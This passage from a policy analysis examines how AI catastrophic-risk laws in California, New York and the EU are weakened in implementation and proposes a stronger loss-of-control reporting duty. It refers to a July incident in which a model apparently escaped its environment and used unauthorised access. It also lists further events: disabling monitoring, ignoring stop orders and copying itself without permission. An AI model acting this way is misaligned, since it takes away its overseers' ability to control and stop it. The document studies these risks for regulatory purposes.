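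By early December, the incidents had led to an investigation, a lawsuit and faster work on two laws, but no new safety duty for developers. The claim that incidents expand catastrophe provisions would be much stronger if California enacted wider reporting and compulsory testing in 2027. If the bills failed, or passed only after legislators made the testing voluntary, public attention to the attack would appear to have faded before the law changed.

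Timing matters because the state's agencies cannot make most of these changes themselves. If the Attorney General had kept the power to redefine terms, he could have proposed in August a wider definition of an incident. Instead, supporters need both chambers to pass a new bill and a governor to sign it while people still remember the attack.

### New York's amendment

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislative leaders had agreed to amend it, a common arrangement in New York. The amendment became law in March 2026.

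The amendment removed the ban on releasing dangerous models, cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, and replaced much of the text with California's definitions and duties. Although it came after Hochul signed the law, it belongs with the cuts made at enactment rather than with drift, because she had made it a condition of signing and no agency had started to apply the law.

One of the losses mattered within months. The June 2025 version covered a model that acted without a user's request, even without an injury, if the incident gave clear evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. The attack on Hugging Face would arguably have qualified under that version, but it probably does not under the amended definition. In any case, no New York duty could have applied in July, because the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

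The amendment kept the act's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is much shorter than California's 15 days. It also strengthened the act by creating an office for frontier AI inside the Department of Financial Services. A large developer must file a statement with the office about its ownership and contacts, keep it up to date and pay a share of the office's costs. The office can also write rules, a power that California's legislature took away from the Attorney General. New York's law can therefore change more than California's during implementation, and the changes could strengthen or weaken it.

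The Attorney General brings the lawsuits and now has an AI unit. The unit should make it easier to judge a developer's technical claims. But if it also handles chatbots, fraud and biased hiring tools, cases about catastrophic risk will have to compete for its time with cases with identifiable victims.

### Catastrophic risk in a financial regulator

The Department of Financial Services supervises banks, insurers and cryptocurrency businesses. Its staff are used to demanding documents from large companies and checking how they manage risk. The department has had cybersecurity rules since 2017, and they require financial companies to report many incidents within 72 hours. The new office can borrow these methods. Because developers pay it fees, its income depends less on the state's yearly budget.

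The department also has a record of acting firmly. In 2012 it threatened to revoke Standard Chartered's licence over transactions linked to Iran, and the bank settled for $340 million while federal agencies were still negotiating. The department has less power over AI developers, which do not need its approval to release a model.

The department's experience could also affect the office's priorities. The multitask model predicts that the office will put more effort into examining cyberattack risks and checking that filings are complete than into loss of control, because the department already knows how to do the first two. Banks and insurers, which the department deals with every day, would also welcome attention to cyberattacks, but few of them have a reason to ask about loss of control.

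A financial regulator may also overlook the risks that AI developers pose to others, because much of its work is to make sure that a company can survive its own mistakes and pay its customers. An AI developer could be rich, well insured and careful with its records while its models put millions of outsiders at risk, and examiners who judged it as they judge banks might find nothing wrong. The act defines catastrophic risk by the harm to people and property, which should guard against this mistake, but the staff still have to apply that definition.

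The office's first hires and rules will be an early test of the prediction. The prediction will look better if most of the hires come from bank supervision and the rules concern ownership statements. If the office instead hires people who have tested frontier models and writes rules on how developers should look for loss of control, its location will have mattered little. A large cyberattack on a bank during the office's first year would make the test harder to interpret, because almost any regulator would then turn to cybersecurity.

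### Grades on the five-step scale

These grades compare the main duties with the enacted text in early December 2026. A grade of 2 means that a duty is operative, and a grade of 4 means that it is not applied.

| Provision | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| California: safety frameworks | 2 | The duty applies, and the Attorney General can seek penalties |
| California: incident reports | 2 | The duty applies, but the statute defines incidents narrowly |
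| California: summaries of risk from in-house use | 2 | Large developers must send them to Cal OES |
| California: whistleblower protection | 2 | It applies to employees |
| California: CalCompute | 4 | It depends on funding, which officials were still trying to secure in November |
| New York: frameworks and incident reports | None yet | The duties start on 1 January 2027 |

The grade for California's frameworks is the least certain. The law is in force, but nobody outside the companies regularly checks whether they follow their frameworks. If a court found that OpenAI had ignored its framework for months without the state noticing, a 4 would be more accurate for that period.

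California's catastrophe provisions have lost little in implementation so far, while CalCompute, the one part of SB 53 with another purpose, has done worse. But the catastrophe duties are cheap. Writing a framework and sending a summary every three months costs a large developer a tiny fraction of what it spends on training, and legislators had already removed the expensive duties, such as outside audits. The grades therefore don't show whether a costly catastrophe duty would have survived as well.

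## Legal designs that limit drift

New York gave its new office for frontier AI the power to write rules, while California left any change to SB 53's definitions to the legislature. Legislators have several other ways to limit how much implementers can change a law. Most of the evidence on these designs comes from environmental, health and financial regulation, because AI laws are so new that they have produced little.

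### Precise lists

A legislature can name what a law covers instead of leaving the choice to an agency. This mainly protects the named items when officials and experts write delegated rules, guidance and codes, because they cannot drop an item that the statute names. The AI Act lists its banned practices in a binding article, and implementation has not removed any of them. But it mentions discrimination as an example of a systemic risk only in a recital, and the drafters of the code of practice made the assessment of that risk conditional.

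US law on air pollution provides a longer record. In the 20 years after the Clean Air Act of 1970, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set limits for only seven hazardous air pollutants. In 1990 Congress itself listed 189, and by 2004 EPA had issued standards for more than 150 kinds of industrial source. The list only partly explains the faster pace, because the 1990 law also set deadlines and specified what would happen if EPA missed them.

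Besides costing votes, precise wording makes mistakes hard to correct, as with SB 53's narrow definition of an incident.

### Deadlines

A deadline for the first rule limits an agency's ability to weaken a duty by doing nothing after the statute passes. *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (Gersen and O'Connell 2008), a study of US agency rules with and without deadlines, found that deadlines had only a modest effect on speed and that agencies facing one were more likely to issue a rule without taking comments first. Skipping comments especially hurts small constituencies that depend on technical arguments.

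US agencies have missed more than 1,400 statutory deadlines, according to Mastrodimos (2023). By July 2013, three years after the Dodd-Frank Act became law, regulators had missed 172 (62 per cent) of the 279 deadlines for its financial rules that had passed, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The Volcker Rule was more than two years late. Regulators usually faced no penalty for being late, and many banks gained from the delay.

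An agency that dislikes a duty can still meet the deadline by issuing a weak rule.

### The hammer provisions of 1984

When Congress sets a deadline for an agency, it can also write a default rule that takes effect if the agency misses it. American lawyers call this a hammer. The best-known hammers are in the Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984, which Congress passed after a scandal over toxic waste had forced out the head of EPA. Many members believed that EPA was unable or unwilling to write the rules that earlier law required. They made the amendments so detailed that many passages read more like an agency's regulations than a statute, according to *The 1984 RCRA Amendments*. Ottinger, in *Strengthening of the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act in 1984*, called their passage "a remarkable feat", so other legislatures may find it hard to pass similar laws.

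The main hammer worked as follows:

1. Congress set dates on which it would become illegal to put each group of hazardous wastes in or on the land.
2. EPA could set a treatment standard for a waste before its date. Companies could then continue to bury waste that met the standard.
3. If EPA set no standard, the ban took effect. For some wastes a milder default applied until May 1990. Companies could use only landfills and ponds with modern safeguards, and had to certify that they had no practical alternative.

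| Wastes | Date of the default | What EPA did |
|---|---|---|
| Solvents and dioxins | November 1986 | Issued standards on time |
| Liquids containing toxic metals, strong acids and similar wastes | July 1987 | Issued a rule on time |
| First third of the remaining wastes | August 1988 | Issued standards for some, and the milder default applied to others |
| Second third | June 1989 | Issued standards for some, and the milder default applied to others |
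| Last third, and any left over | May 1990 | Issued the remaining standards |

The hammer changed who gained from delay. Suppose treating its waste would cost a factory $2 million a year and a complete ban would cost it $10 million a year. Without a hammer, the factory saves $2 million for every year that EPA is late. If a hammer imposes the ban when EPA misses its deadline, each year of delay costs the factory $8 million more than treatment would, so it wants EPA to finish on time.

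The same statute also set an ordinary deadline, with no default if EPA missed it. EPA had until 1 March 1985 to issue standards for certain underground tanks, and it missed the date. The Environmental Law Reporter (1986) records that environmentalists sued and blamed interference by the White House budget office. The court ordered EPA to finish the standards that year. The comparison favours the hammer but is not entirely fair, because EPA had less than four months for the tanks and two years for the solvents.

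Speed probably did make the land disposal rules worse. In 1986 EPA proposed limits that took account of health risks, then replaced them with limits based on what the best available treatment could achieve, which was easier to establish. In 1989 a federal court told the agency to explain that choice better. In 1992 the court struck down parts of the 1990 rule, partly because they let companies dilute some wastes without treating the toxic substances in them. EPA spent much of the 1990s on later phases of the programme, which *Historical Information about the Hazardous Waste Land Disposal Restrictions (LDR) Program* lists separately from the early rules. It also postponed some bans by up to two years, as the statute allowed, where the country lacked the capacity to treat the waste. Even so, a flawed but working programme was in force by 1990, whereas the financial regulators had no final rule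 for many of their duties.

A default puts little pressure on an agency if it would only put into effect a proposal the agency already likes. Under the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990, whose hammers the R Street Institute (2018) also cites, the Food and Drug Administration's own proposals would become final rules if the agency missed its deadline. The agency missed it by about two months and replaced the proposals before companies had to follow them.

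The legislature must also be willing to let the default take effect. The AI Act's original start date for high-risk duties was a kind of hammer, because the duties were to apply whether or not the standards were ready. When the standards were late, legislators postponed the date. Congress left the 1984 dates in place, perhaps because EPA could still soften their effects for wastes that nobody had the capacity to treat.

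### Separate offices and their budgets

A separate office with its own income protects enforcement, because its staff cannot be reassigned to other goals and legislators cannot easily cut its funding. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created in 2010, gets its money from the Federal Reserve instead of the yearly budget. This kept it running for more than a decade despite repeated attempts in Congress to take control of its funding.

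The arrangement worked less well against the president, because an office with guaranteed funding can still have a head who does not want to spend it. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the president could dismiss the bureau's director at will. In February 2025 the acting director, a Trump appointee, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter. That July, Congress cut the maximum the bureau could request by almost half.

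Insulation can also cut an agency off from a president who supports its work. *Presidential Administration* (Kagan 2001) argued that presidential control can serve people who want more regulation as well as those who want less. Jonathan Macey drew attention to another design choice, whether an agency covers one industry or many. The drawback of a specialist AI office is that it would hear mostly from a few large developers.

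The EU's AI Office is part of the Commission, which also negotiates trade with the United States. Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the AI Act in Parliament, has called for the Office to have "operational independence", according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

### Rights to sue

Lawsuits can protect both rulemaking and enforcement. In the national forests, they gave wildlife protection the force it had lacked under the 1960 act. A right to sue works best when the law also sets a deadline or a precise duty. According to Open Casebook, US courts rarely rule that an agency has delayed unreasonably unless the statute sets a specific date for a specific action.

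The EU has a similar remedy, which is open to member states but usually not to citizens or campaign groups. A law on biocides, such as disinfectants and rat poison, required the Commission to define hormone-disrupting chemicals by December 2013. Provisional criteria applied in the meantime. Sweden sued, and in 2015 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had broken the law by missing the deadline. The Commission adopted the definition in September 2017, almost four years late.

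Giving people a right to sue probably helps provisions on individual rights more than provisions on catastrophic risk. A job applicant rejected by a hiring tool can point to her own loss. US federal courts normally require an actual or imminent injury, which is hard to show for a disaster that has not happened. A legislature could partly solve this by giving people a right to information, because anyone can sue an agency that refuses to give them a document they requested under the Freedom of Information Act. Lawsuits also take money and staff time, and they let plaintiffs and judges decide which of an agency's duties come first.

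### Procedures that favour chosen groups

McCubbins, Noll and Weingast argued that a legislature can influence agency decisions it does not foresee. It does this by "stacking the deck", their term for designing procedures that give the enacting coalition's supporters early information, a right to speak or a favourable burden of proof. For example, US law requires a drug company to show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. If the regulator instead had to show that a medicine was dangerous, the same doubtful evidence would lead to the opposite decision. Because the advantage is built into each decision, it should limit both bureaucratic and coalitional drift.

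Balla (1998), in *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, tested part of this claim on Medicare, the US health insurance programme that mainly serves older people. In 1989 Congress ordered a new schedule of doctors' fees to move money from surgeons and other specialists to family doctors and others who provided basic care. The agency running Medicare published a proposal in 1991, took comments and revised it. If notice and comment favours the groups Congress wanted to help, the agency should have responded more to doctors who expected to gain from the new fees, but Balla found that it responded more to those who expected to lose.

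The result counts against the idea that comments automatically protect the enacting coalition. It is weaker evidence against deck-stacking in general, because notice and comment is open to everyone and the losers had the most to complain about. Balla also warned that Congress might still have influenced the agency in other ways. A better test of deck-stacking would be a procedure that gives a named group a power nobody else has.

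### The scientific panel's power to alert the AI Office

The AI Act lets its scientific panel of 60 independent experts send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if the panel suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at Union level or belongs in the systemic-risk class (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026). An alert needs a simple majority (31 members). The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a company if 20 members support the request.

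The alert protects enforcement if the AI Office overlooks a risk or finds it politically awkward. However, the Commission doesn't have to act on it. *Recital 163*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, describes alerts as triggering follow-ups such as investigations, but Article 90, in the text on ai-act-law.eu, provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers. The panel also depends on the office it is supposed to warn. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (European Commission, 2025) has the AI Office help run the panel's secretariat and lets it refuse the panel's requests for information. Members can prepare an alert on their own initiative, but they are paid only for tasks the Office has requested.

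The Commission had not announced any qualified alert by early December 2026. It appointed the panel only in June, and members have so far influenced enforcement less formally. They held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October and then supplied questions for the Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. An alert would have added little to these cases because the Office was already investigating them, but the power to issue one would matter more if the Office stopped making such requests.

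The panel's membership appears to favour the provisions on catastrophic risk. The European Commission's membership list includes Yoshua Bengio and several specialists in testing models for deception and loss of control, and the chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, has long studied catastrophic risk. The panel also covers manipulation and has some experts on law and ethics. Rights organisations have seats on a separate Advisory Forum, which cannot issue alerts.

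### One reporting duty in two versions

Suppose a legislature wants developers to report incidents in which they lose control of a model. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, defines loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. The definition explains the concept well, but a company could argue for weeks about whether its control was "reliable". The strong version below therefore starts from events that engineers can observe.

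| Element | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Reportable event | A "serious" loss of control, which the authority will define | Any listed event, or any other that meets the UN panel's definition |
| Period covered | After release | Training, testing, in-house use and release |
| Company's deadline | "Without undue delay" | 72 hours for a short report |
| Authority's deadline | None | Six months to publish rules on which incidents need a full report |
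| Default | The duty waits for the authority's definition | Every event needs a full report until the authority publishes its rules |
| Money | The authority's general budget | A separate unit that developers' fees pay for |
| Right to sue | None | Anyone can sue if the authority fails to publish yearly figures |
| Expert alert | The authority may respond | The authority opens an inquiry within 30 days or publishes its reasons for refusing |
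| Revision | When the authority thinks it necessary | Every 18 months, with the old list in force until a new one replaces it |

The list would contain five events, which would count even if nobody was injured: a model leaving the computing environment its developer set for it, using passwords or access that nobody gave it, disabling monitoring, continuing after an order to stop, and copying itself to another machine without permission.

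The Hugging Face attack would meet at least the first two descriptions. Under the weak version, the authority could define "serious" so that only incidents with injuries counted, much as California's legislators did. The strong version would also settle whether the duty covers tests, which lawyers dispute under the EU's Act. According to The New Indian Express, the Commission maintains that the Act applies from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) considers the July attack reportable but warns that future incidents may not be.

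The default would also create a lot of work. If developers reported 400 events a year and an official needed 50 hours to assess each full report, the authority would need 20,000 hours, or more than 12 full-time staff at 1,600 hours each. If it instead spent one hour on each short report and asked for a full one in a tenth of cases, it would need 2,400 hours, or one and a half staff. Both the authority and the companies would therefore have a reason to want the sorting rules on time. But an overwhelmed authority might leave the reports unread.

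Even the strong version would miss incidents that the company itself misses, as OpenAI did in July. It would also need the capacity to verify companies' own declarations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders that asks the EU to build this capacity and warns that the Act's most demanding duties depend on such declarations.

### Whether precise text becomes outdated

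Critics of precise drafting usually object that AI changes too quickly. The AI Act's compute threshold supports this objection, as does the American list of air pollutants, to which EPA added nothing until 2022. Broad wording avoids this problem. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* argues that the Act should stay relevant as AI advances because it focuses on risks and objectives instead of a fixed list of technologies.

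The objection is stronger for numbers, such as the compute threshold, than for descriptions of behaviour. The US Commerce Department's 2024 proposal to ask about self-replication and models that evade human control still matches concerns in 2026. A list of events should therefore stay relevant longer than a threshold, although agents may find ways to escape control that nobody has thought to list. The strong version's broader definition would cover some of these.

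Supporters of precise text reply that the legislature can schedule revisions, but this works only if the revisions happen. US law requires EPA to review its main air quality standards every five years, yet EPA left its 1978 limit for lead unchanged until 2008. A lawsuit had by then forced it to carry out a review, and it cut the limit by 90 per cent. A revision date needs the same support as any other deadline, such as a right to sue. The old list should also stay in force until the authority revises it. Opponents would then gain much less from delay than if the reporting duty expired whenever the authority failed to revise it.

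### Why some reforms last

Legislators can repeal any of these safeguards, so a well-drafted duty also needs continuing political support. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik followed several major US reforms after enactment to find out why some lasted. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many tax breaks in return for lower rates. Within a few years Congress began raising rates and adding new breaks, because the groups that wanted tax breaks could still lobby the same committees.

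Airline deregulation lasted. The 1978 law provided for abolishing the agency that controlled fares and routes, so airlines could no longer ask it for protection from competitors. Airlines also reorganised their networks around the new freedom, which made returning to the old system expensive. Patashnik concluded that reforms last when they break up the arrangements that supported the old policy and lead powerful groups to invest in the new one. He based this on a small number of cases whose outcomes he already knew, so his conclusion is better at explaining past reforms than at predicting new ones.

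If he is right, the incident reporting duty will be more likely to survive once other businesses depend on it. Insurers might use the reports to set prices, and banks might use them to decide which models to buy. Audit firms would have the clearest reason to defend the duty, because they could sell developers the checks it requires. But their income would depend on the number of audits, not the number of problems found, so they might still let the audits become superficial.
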